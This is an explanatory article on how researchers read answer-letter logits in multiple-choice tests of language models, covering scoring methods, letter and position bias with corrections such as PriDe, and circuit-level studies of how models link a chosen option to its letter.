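# What answer-letter logits reveal about a language model's knowledge and reasoning

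## What is being measured when researchers read a model's answer letter?

Multiple-choice tests are among the most common ways of measuring what a large language model knows. The tester gives the model a question with lettered options, ends the prompt with a cue such as "Answer:", and reads the scores, called answer-letter logits, that the model assigns to A, B, C and D at that point. The option whose letter scores highest counts as the model's answer. MMLU, a popular benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, works this way, and *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) still describes comparing letter scores as the standard protocol.

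Researchers who study how models work internally rely on the same scores, because they need a number that goes up or down when they disturb some part of the computation. A good deal of what they conclude about knowledge and reasoning therefore rests on four numbers, and on the assumption that the winning letter reflects what the model knows. A simple question shows what goes into those numbers:

> What is the capital of Australia? A. Sydney B. Canberra C. Melbourne D. Perth. Answer:

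The right letter is B. Sydney, the largest city, is the tempting mistake.

### Tokens, logits and layers

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Short common words are usually single tokens and rarer ones take several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, needs four for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. At each step the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary: a raw score, positive or negative, for that token as the next piece of text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results:

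p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_v)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the other logits are. To produce a whole sentence, the software repeatedly appends one token to the prompt and runs the model again.

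Even "the logit of D" is ambiguous, because "D" and "D" with a space before it are different tokens (numbers 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1). Researchers differ on which one they read. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two on 15 open models. On MMLU, the token with the space gave higher accuracy for every model, always by less than 2.5 points, but that was enough to move first place from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. On another benchmark, HellaSwag, the same choice changed the Qwen model's accuracy by over 11%.

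The logits come from a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. At each token position, the transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer in turn reads from it and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer has attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a fairly typical small one, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers.

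A position can receive information from earlier positions but not from later ones, so in the Australia prompt only the last position, at the colon after "Answer", can receive information from the whole prompt. The model multiplies that position's final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to produce a list of logits, including those for A, B, C and D. Anything the model computes at an earlier position, such as the word "Canberra", can influence the letter only if attention heads carry it to the last position.

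### Three tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as which option is correct, from a model's hidden states (its internal vectors). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

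Activation patching does test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention among the method's other names. For the Australia question, the altered prompt, called the counterfactual prompt, might swap Sydney and Canberra so that the right letter becomes A. If copying the last position's state at some layer from that run into the original run changes the answer from B to A, that state held enough information to determine the letter.

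The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at each intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, to produce a ranking of tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and cautioned that it reveals only part of what is going on. The top-ranked token at a middle layer may not be the top-ranked token at the end, and information that later layers depend on may not yet resemble any particular token, as Lincroft and colleagues warn.

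All of this requires access to a model's internals, and companies generally don't provide even a complete list of logits for their closed models. Most of the mechanistic evidence about answer letters therefore comes from open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer.

### Four ways to score the same question

Letter scoring takes as the model's answer the option whose letter has the highest logit. For the Australia question, it compares the logits of the four answer letters and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

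Text scoring instead ranks the options by how likely their wording is as a continuation of the prompt, for example by comparing the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney". When an option has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Every extra token multiplies in another number below 1, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so researchers often use the average log-probability per token. The prompt may or may not list the options.

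A tester can also let the model reply in its own words and then work out which option it chose. A person can easily classify a reply like "The capital is Canberra, so the answer is B", but a program has more trouble because models phrase their answers differently. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) note that hand-written matching rules break easily and that using a strong proprietary model as the judge is expensive and opaque. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to classify the replies, with extra categories for refusals and for replies that accept none of the options.

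Finally, the tester can drop the options, ask "What is the capital of Australia?", and grade the free-form answer. The model no longer has to choose from a list or produce a letter, but somebody has to decide whether "Canberra, in the ACT" counts as correct.

These methods can disagree about the same model on the same item. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared letter scoring, text scoring and free generation, among other methods, on questions about irony, metaphor, humor and similar language use. They graded the freely written answers by hand. For OpenAI's text-davinci-002, each of the three methods did best on some kinds of question. Letter scoring was the most stable overall, though free generation did slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The test set was small and the models are now old, so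 the ranking may not carry over to newer models, but the results show that the four methods are not interchangeable.

### Why the letter is attractive

Letter scoring takes less computation than text scoring. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022), text scoring a question with n options takes n passes through the model, or 2n with one common correction, while letter scoring takes one pass and reads a single token. Grading is automatic because nobody has to interpret a paragraph. The prompt also includes all the options, so the model can compare them, whereas traditional text scoring scores each option without showing the model the others.

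A deeper problem with text scoring is that one answer can have many wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, where the right option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is just as sensible but isn't on the list, and so leave "Whirlpool bath" with less than "Puddle". In another example, which asks for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives a higher probability to "USA" than to "Canada", but the order reverses when "USA" is rewritten as "U.S. of A." The paper's remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, so that the score measures how much the question raised the option's probability.

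The probability a model gives to an answer's full text also depends on how ordinary the wording is. Robinson and colleagues imagine asking a model which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*. The real line may get a lower probability than the others because its language is unusual. Scoring the letter avoids this, since "B" is equally short and grammatical whichever option it labels.

Letter scoring also suited the models researchers first used it on, which were early base models trained only to continue text. These models followed instructions poorly, and their free continuations were often impossible to interpret, but researchers could still get an answer by ranking the options by probability. Wang and colleagues argue that this justification is weaker for chat models, which can reply directly and may well start with "Sure!" instead of a letter.

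### The letters' share and the whole vocabulary

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only five tokens matter after the Australia prompt. The logits in this invented case are:

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability among all five | Probability among the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 7.0 | 1,096.6 | 83.3% | – |
| A | 4.1 | 60.3 | 4.6% | 27.3% |
| B | 5.0 | 148.4 | 11.3% | 67.3% |
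| C | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| D | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.3% | 2.0% |

Letter scoring marks this model correct, and a researcher who normalizes over the letters alone would report 67% confidence in Canberra. But B has only about 11% of the overall probability, and the four letters together have about 17%. The model's most likely first token is "The". The sentence might then continue "capital of Australia is Canberra" or "answer is A", and the letter logits don't show which.

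The restricted calculation can't show any of this, because every token outside the four letters cancels out. If the logit of "The" were 12, the letters would share about 0.14% of the probability, and B would still have 67% of that share. If it were 0, the letters would share 99.5%, and B would again have 67% of that. Letter scoring therefore gives identical results for a model that hardly ever starts with a letter and one that almost always does.

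*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) measured the total probability that six models, most of them from the GPT-3 family, put on the listed answers. When the prompt had lettered options and one solved example, the total was close to 100% for all six. The invented case is therefore more like a chat model given no example of answering with just a letter than a model given a well-prepared prompt.

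The total probability on the options mostly reflects whether a model has picked up the format, though, not whether it knows the answer. When the researchers showed models the MMLU options without the question, the average probability on the options rose from 0% to 67%, while accuracy rose only about 6 points. Adding the question raised the probability by about 3 more points and accuracy by about 12. Two of the base models were most accurate with the prompt format that led them to put the least probability on the options.

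Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the probability outside the listed answers cannot change the winner if it is smaller than the gap between the top two, even if all of it belongs to the runner-up. The Australia case is far from meeting this condition, because 83% of the probability lies outside the letters and B leads A by less than 7 points.

Looking only at the letter with the highest logit also discards information, because the logits can identify the right answer even when that letter is wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, construct a minimal example with two candidates. The first always gets a logit of 0. The second gets −2 when the first is correct and −1 when the second is correct. The first candidate always has the higher logit, so the model is wrong in half the cases, but the second logit always identifies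 the right answer.

### From an answer to a letter

To answer "B" when the correct option is "Canberra", a model has to link the option's content to its letter in the prompt. Robinson and colleagues named this symbol binding and tested for it by reordering the options. A model that binds well should pick the same content in any order.

Their results suggest that it can affect scores a great deal. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, GPT-3 scored 41.4% by letter and 57.4% by the best version of text scoring. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on computer code, scored 83.0% by letter and 65.6% by text. The extra training raised the text score by about 8 points and the letter score by more than 40. Codex had probably become much better at handling lettered lists, and GPT-3 had known more than its letter score indicated, since training on code is unlikely to have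 taught the model that much elementary science.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) more cleanly separate knowing an answer from producing its letter. Their prompts state the answer, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tested wrote the right color every time when given no options, but some couldn't reliably produce the right letter when given lettered options.

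The answer letter also depends on whether the model follows the format at all, which the invented model, with 83% on "The", mostly doesn't. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) describes the multiple-choice format as a second task on top of the original one, so a wrong letter may come from misunderstanding the question, the format or both. A model could favor Canberra and still output A because it is biased toward that letter or toward the first option in the list. It could also rank B highest and then choose Sydney in its written reply. And B might rank highest even if the model knows nothing about Australia, since a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

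A model's answer letter depends on whether the model finds the answer, links it to the right letter and follows the format. The letter logits measure only the combined effect of these steps. When is the letter good evidence that the model found the answer?

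## How much of the choice comes from the letter or its position?

Choosing a letter is poor evidence that a model found the answer if the model would have favored that letter anyway. This can happen through letter bias, a preference for a label such as A regardless of the option attached to it, or position bias, a preference for a place in the list, such as the first, regardless of its label or content. Ordinary questions always list A first, so a model that picks A too often could have either bias or both.

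### Moving answers and changing labels

The simplest test puts the correct answer at A on every question, then at B, and so on, and compares the accuracies. A model that responded only to content would score about the same each time. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues ran this test on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5-turbo did best at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%). With every correct answer at A, Llama-30B beat GPT-3.5-turbo, which had led it by 14 points in the original order.

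This test can reveal a bias but can't show whether it comes from the letter or the position, because each letter always appears in the same position. Zheng and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. They computed the model's accuracy on the questions where each letter was correct, and measured bias as the standard deviation of those accuracies. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the bias was 5.5 points with the usual labels and 5.1 with shuffled ones. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option. They concluded that the letters were the main cause of the bias. It was 3.8 points with numbers instead of letters and 6.8 with lowercase letters, so it isn't specific to capitals.

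But removing the labels also changes how the model answers, which could account for some of the drop. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests the two changes separately on 191 visual questions, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text. Switching from letter scoring to text scoring made the choices more consistent even with the letters still in the prompt, and removing the letters helped further. Some sensitivity to order remained, which can't be letter bias because there were no letters left. Zheng and colleagues also found pronounced remaining sensitivity in some open models, including Llama-30B and Falcon-40B. In Llama 2 70B, the bias rose slightly on two of three benchmarks once the labels were gone, so letter bias and position bias may have been partly canceling each other out.

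Another test reverses the labels, so that D is at the top and A at the bottom. A model with letter bias toward A keeps choosing A, while one that prefers the first position switches to D. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) used this test in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, on questions that ask which description fits a picture of, for example, a bird or a car. They made the questions harder by making the wrong descriptions more similar to the right one. On easy questions, all three of their models chose the letters fairly evenly. On hard ones, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as it should have, whether A was at the top or the bottom, which is letter bias. Qwen2.5-VL-3B favored C in the normal order and D when D came first, which looks like a mixture of letter and position bias. InternVL2_5-8B stayed close to balanced.

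A drop in accuracy after replacing letters with rare symbols is harder to interpret, because it may come from a failure of symbol binding, where the model is worse at linking those symbols to the options, and not from a bias toward A. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) cites earlier work in which emoji labels lowered accuracy more than reordering the options did. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that accuracy on visual questions varies with the set of labels and is higher for sets where certain attention heads focus more decisively on one label.

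### A prior times a content term

Zheng and colleagues proposed a simple model of the bias. The probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for that letter times a content term for the option it labels:

P(letter i) = prior(i) × content(option at i) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that on the Australia question a model's prior is .40 for A and .20 for each other letter, and that its content terms are .35 for Sydney, .45 for Canberra and .10 each for Melbourne and Perth. The products are .14, .09, .02 and .02, which sum to .27, so A gets the highest probability, about 52%. In logits, the prior adds 0.69 to A relative to the other letters, while the content terms favor Canberra over Sydney by only 0.25.

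Rotating the options gives the following probabilities in this invented case:

| Options at A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Perth | 51.9% | 33.3% | 7.4% | 7.4% | Sydney |
| Perth, Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | 18.2% | 31.8% | 40.9% | 9.1% | Canberra |
| Melbourne, Perth, Sydney, Canberra | 18.2% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 40.9% | Canberra |
| Canberra, Melbourne, Perth, Sydney | 62.1% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 24.1% | Canberra |

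The prior can be recovered from these numbers without knowing the right answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(letter i) = log prior(i) + log content(option at i) − log Z

Over the four rotations, each letter labels each option once, so the averages of the content term and of log Z are the same for all letters. Any difference between the letters' average log-probabilities must therefore come from the prior, and applying softmax to those averages gives the prior. Here the geometric mean of column A is twice that of each other column, so the prior is .40/.20/.20/.20. Dividing the first row by this prior and rescaling recovers .35/.45/.10/.10, which makes B the most probable answer.

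Rotating every question would take four times as much compute. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, rotates only a small sample of questions, such as 5%, and averages their priors. It then divides the answer probabilities on the remaining questions by that average. Because the letter A stays first in every rotation, the estimated prior combines letter bias and position bias, so PriDe can correct for both together but can't separate them.

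The product assumption fails if an option's support depends on its neighbors or its place, or if the preference for a letter depends on which options are present. Using one average prior also requires the bias to be similar across questions. But Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that their models' biases grew with difficulty, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B even changed which letter it favored. Solved examples in the prompt can also shift the prior. Llama-30B disfavored C with no examples and favored it with five. Researchers can check the product assumption on any four-option question, because the four rotations give 12 independent log-ratios between letters and the product model has only six free parameters to fit them.

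### Where the bias sits inside a model

If the prior adds a fixed amount to some letters' logits, a component near the output could produce it. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) found such components in GPT-2, a family of small models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 Large chose A on at least 97% of the questions in each of five test sets, although A was never the correct answer. It still preferred A when the questions were random words.

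An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed "value vectors", with weights that depend on the input. Li and Gao applied the logit lens to these vectors and traced much of the preference for A to a few of them in late layers. One such vector in GPT-2 Large most strongly promotes the tokens "A" and "An". They subtracted the unembedding direction for A from this one vector and added eight times the direction for other letters. The model then chose the right letter on 96.7% of the held-out ARC science questions that it had previously answered with A.

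That accuracy doesn't show that the bias had been masking knowledge. GPT-2 Large almost certainly lacks the knowledge to answer that many questions, and since A was never correct, shifting its choices away from A could only raise accuracy. The paper also uses the same notation for the added direction and the correct letter, so the edit may have supplied the answers. The experiment is good evidence that one late vector contributes to the preference for A, but it shows little else.

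Some late attention heads also attended more to A than to the correct letter. Swapping those two attention weights fixed most answers in one task for GPT-2 Medium but did little elsewhere. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) describe another method, which finds a bias direction in the final layer and prunes the unembedding weights that interact with it. They suggest a different mechanism for position bias, in which reordering the options changes the positional information attached to each option's tokens and so affects how strongly attention heads attend to them.

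### Which recent models still show a bias

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on about 14,000 MMLU questions with newer models. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model's accuracy was with the correct answer in its worst position than in its best. The models weren't in "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering.

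| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model is clearly the worst when answering directly, but the gap doesn't follow size very well among the rest. Qwen3-235B, for example, has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B. Reasoning before answering helps more consistently, and DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode shrank the gap further. The gap can be much larger in other languages than in English. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese. All these figures come from letters the models wrote, so they don't directly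 measure the logits.

Reasoning before answering doesn't always reduce position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured this bias in economic choices meant to reveal a model's preferences. Asking for an explanation first raised the estimated bias of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.17 to 2.63 and reversed the direction of Qwen3-8B's. Perhaps reasoning reduces bias mainly when it can establish that one option is right.

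For closed models, some apparent order effects are just randomness. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested three GPT models on the same MMLU questions with the answer options in four orders, and ran one of those orders twice. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when the order stayed the same and 1.6% when it changed. For GPT-6 Luna the figures were 16.8% and 21.0%, so reordering had some effect, but a much smaller one than a test without the repeat would suggest.

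Studies disagree about how much the letter and its position each matter, partly because many run only the answer-moving test. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) found that some models avoid D instead of favoring A, but acknowledged that their test can't show whether the letter or the last place is responsible. The models also differ. In *MORABLES* (2025), Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues found that renaming the labels had little effect on results for questions about the morals of fables, though some open models still preferred particular letters.

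Examples in the prompt are another source of disagreement. Nowak and colleagues tested 13 open models on questions made of random words, where accuracy should be 25%. After five solved examples, some models scored above 95%. When the researchers moved the correct answer in the questions, they also moved it in the examples, so a model could succeed by copying the pattern. GPT-OSS explicitly referred to the examples in its reasoning. When the options were labeled with dashes and the models wrote out their answers, several models' accuracy fell close to 25%. A study that includes examples may therefore measure this copying as well as any preference the model already had.

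### What corrections change

Ok and colleagues show that a common bias score mixes two behaviors. In the invented Australia case, the model chooses Canberra in three rotations and Sydney in one, so its answer "flips". The letters it chooses are A, C, D and A. Had it always chosen Canberra, it would have chosen each letter exactly once. Only questions that flip can therefore make the overall letter counts uneven, and it follows that:

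SD of letter shares = flip rate × SD of letter shares among flipping questions

The flip rate is the fraction of questions whose chosen option changes across the rotations. The skew measures how strongly the answers that flip lean toward particular letters. A model that flips on 40% of questions can get the same score as one that flips on 20% but has twice the skew.

The distinction matters because corrections affect the two factors differently. PriDe mostly reduces the skew. An alternative asks each question in the given order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the largest product. This mostly reduces the flip rate. Ok and colleagues compared the two on open models of up to 72 billion parameters, using benchmarks with four or more options:

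| Correction | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter (points) | Model pairs that change rank with order | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in questions always wrong in the same way (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe narrows the accuracy gap but hardly changes how many answers flip, since 3.5% of questions stop flipping and 2.7% start. If every question had the same prior in every order, dividing out that prior would stop the flips, as it does in the invented case. Ok and colleagues don't determine whether the remaining flips come from errors in the estimated prior, from preferences specific to a question or from some other failure of the product model.

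Reversal pairs A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D but not one that favors the outer letters over the inner ones. It fails on the original order of the Australia question, where Sydney moves from A to D and Canberra from B to C, but Sydney still scores higher, .0098 to .0081 before normalization. Reversal also makes many answers stable on the same wrong option, as the last column of the table shows.

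Averaging over all 24 orders removes order dependence but takes up to 24 times as much compute. Guda and colleagues instead fine-tuned models to reduce the variance of each option's probability across orders, and cut that variance by 58% on average. They also had to penalize uncertainty, because a model could otherwise become perfectly consistent by giving every option the same probability.

### Near-ties

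A prior that adds 0.69 to A's logit can change the answer only when the best option leads the option at A by less than 0.69. Bias should therefore change answers only on close questions, and two studies support this. When Ok and colleagues randomly paired a question whose answer flipped with one whose answer was stable, the flipped question had the smaller gap between its top two letters in about 85% of pairs. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to an option already among the model's top two.

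One of the flipping questions asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, answers A in all four rotations. In the original order A is "heat", so letter scoring counts the model as correct. In the other three, "heat" gets 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability among the letters, and whichever option is at A gets more. The model gives "heat" substantial probability every time, but its preference for the letter A, or for the first position, determines its answer. A researcher who saw only one order would therefore conclude that the model knows the answer or that it doesn't, depending on the order.

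A single letter is least reliable on questions like this, where the right option has real support but doesn't clearly win, and these questions especially interest researchers who study hidden knowledge. The problem extends beyond small models and factual questions. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between an original machine-learning study design and a version with a planted flaw, and they often picked the original in only one of the two orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of cases. The model could find the flaw, but its choice still depended on the order. On close questions, researchers therefore need to see the answer in every rotation before they treat a letter as a sign of knowledge or ignorance.

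## How does a model turn a chosen option into a letter?

A model that has chosen Canberra in the Australia question still has to output "B", and that letter is at a different place in the prompt from the word "Canberra". Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of how a model gets from the chosen option to its letter, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. They studied Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, on six MMLU subjects that it handles well. Their prompts ended in "Answer: (" so that the next token should be a bare letter.

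### The components that write the letter

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final logits are a sum of contributions from every attention head and MLP, apart from a common scaling factor. Lieberum and colleagues multiplied each component's output at the last position by the unembedding matrix to find its direct effect, which is how much it raises the correct letter's logit relative to the other three. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, so these are fewer than 1% of its 5,200 components.

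A component with a large direct effect may still make no difference to the output, because later layers can cancel what it adds. The researchers therefore ran the model on one question while patching in the outputs of all 45 components from another question with a different right letter. The model then mostly gave the second question's letter. When they patched the components one at a time, the two with the largest direct effects changed the output much less than expected. Almost all of the 45 also had a negative overall effect when the right answer was B, which the researchers couldn't explain. The evidence that the components affect the answer as a group is therefore stronger than the evidence for most of them individually.

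The heads fall roughly into four types. "Correct letter" heads attend from the last position to the label of the right option. "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed label, whichever option is right. "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four labels, and "amplification" heads seem to strengthen information already at the last few tokens. A single letter head generally can't pick out the right answer by itself. It could plausibly produce a letter bias, although Lieberum and colleagues didn't test that.

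### Queries, keys and values

To see how a correct letter head finds its label, it helps to know how attention works. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The query at the last position and the keys at all positions up to it determine where the head takes information from. The values are the information it takes. If q is the query, k_i is the key at position i and d is the length of these vectors, then:

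score(i) = q · k_i / √d

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head sums the values using these weights, and one more matrix transforms the sum into the output that the head adds to the stream. If the scores at A, B, C and D were 1, 4, 1 and 1, and the other tokens had negligible weight, B would get 87% of the head's attention.

For the Australia question, the route that Lieberum and colleagues propose runs as follows:

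1. At each label, MLPs in the early and middle layers write which letter it is. They do this in the same way whichever option is right.
2. "Content gatherer" heads attend from the last position to the end of the right option's text, "Canberra", and bring information about it to the last position.
3. The correct letter heads use this information to form a query, which matches the key at B better than the keys at the other labels.
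4. They copy the letter's identity from B to the last position, which raises the logit of B.

The main content gatherer is head 18 in layer 24. It has little direct effect on the logits but a large total effect, because its output changes which label the later heads attend to. Content gatherers sometimes divide their attention between two options, perhaps when the model is uncertain which is right. The correct letter head with the largest direct effect is head 62 in layer 40.

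The correct letter heads, which write the letter, attend to the labels and not to the options' text. The model therefore doesn't use the simpler method of copying each letter onto the text that follows it and then reading "B" off the end of "Canberra". The B token can't encode whether its own option is correct, because it comes before "Canberra" and information flows only forward. The information about which label to pick must therefore come from somewhere else, and the content gatherers supply it. However, a label can hold information about the options before it. The C token could reflect that Canberra has already appeared, and Lieberum and colleagues think that a head in layer 30 may use some version of this. They also caution that they haven't confirmed every step in the route.

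### A code for "second item in the list"

The query and the keys must share a code for which label to pick. To find this code, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average query and the average key, then found the directions in which the remainders varied most. Three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation, and a correct letter head restricted to those three worked as well as the full head. The keys formed four clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries pointed toward the cluster of the right letter, though less neatly.

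With four labels, finding three dimensions doesn't show whether the code means "second item" or "the letter B", because the centers of any four clusters span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. Changing the prompt gives better evidence. Using new separators between the options or removing the opening sentence made little difference. Since the patched prompts differed in length, the code can't simply be the label's token position.

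With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, however, the three-dimensional subspace recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The loss is the negative log-probability of the right letter, and recovering it means lowering it to its value with unrestricted heads. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly to begin with, and the correct letter heads didn't seem to contribute at all. The values at the number tokens looked intact, but the heads barely attended to them. The subspace may partly encode "Nth item in a list" and partly something specific to A, B, C and D. Or it may encode a general list position that works better with ABCD lists because Chinchilla saw many more of them than OEBP lists in training.

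In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that a code for list places can be this compact. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that put nine objects in nine lettered boxes and asked which box one object was in. They isolated the part of the query–key match that depends on an object's place in the list. This part usually took up two or three dimensions, although nine places could have filled eight, and the number didn't seem to depend on how many objects there were. A separate subspace of nine or ten dimensions encoded which object it was. Swapping two boxes' coordinates in either subspace moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one, and swapping them in both subspaces moved most of it.

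### The same step in Olmo, Llama and Qwen

Chinchilla isn't public, so other researchers can't check the circuit directly. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for the corresponding step in Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. They tested the models on MMLU, HellaSwag (a sentence-completion benchmark) and their color questions, which state the answer.

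Their main experiment used two versions of each question, with the right answer at A in one and at B in the other, and included only questions that the model answered correctly in both. They copied the last position's state from the B version into the A version, one layer at a time. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, the answer generally stayed at A when they copied the state from before layer 24, but changed to B when they copied it from layer 24. They broke this effect down by component and traced it to a single attention head. The key layers were much the same for all three sets of questions, even though Olmo was far better at the colors than at MMLU. Llama and Qwen also relied on a few middle layers, though not the same ones.

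A researcher who used only the logit lens would place this step too late. At layer 24 the right letter doesn't yet stand out from the rest of the vocabulary, and its logit increases most at layers 26 and 29. Layer 24 therefore seems to bring in information that determines the letter, which later layers turn into a high score for its token.

At this last stage, Olmo's MLPs raise the logits of all four letters by about the same amount, and attention heads create the difference between them. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer contribute noticeably to any letter. The MLP result doesn't quite match Chinchilla, where most of the 13 important MLPs strongly raised the logits of one or two particular letters when those letters were correct. Wiegreffe and colleagues averaged over questions, which could hide some specialization in Olmo's MLPs, or the two models may differ.

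Unusual letter labels can add a stage. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave more probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the letters in the prompt at layer 29. Qwen did the same at layer 23 of 28. When the labels were 1 to 4, A to D never gained much probability. The late switch may help explain why some models do badly with unusual labels, since few layers remain to correct a mistake.

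Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched between a version with letters and a version with numbers, keeping the right option in the same place. This time the key layer was 29, not 24. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the right option's place in the list, and layer 29 the symbol at that place.

### Telling the place from the letter

That suggestion is hard to check by moving the right answer from A to B, because its place and its letter change together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside models, used prompts that separate the two. Their hypothesis is that the model first computes an ordering ID, an internal code for an item's place in a list, and then looks up the label at that place:

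prompt → place of the right option → label at that place

One of their prompts states that salmon meat is pink and asks what color it is. The options are A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink. In one counterfactual prompt, they become E. gray, Z. black, F. pink and L. white, so the right option moves from fourth place to third and its label changes from D to F. What the model answers after a state from this prompt replaces the corresponding state in the original run depends on what that state carries:

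| What the copied state carries | Answer to the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Neither the place nor the letter | D |
| The place, "third" | C |
| The letter, "F" | F |

C is the wrong answer to both prompts, so the model is very unlikely to give it unless it has taken "third" from one prompt and looked up the third label in the other.

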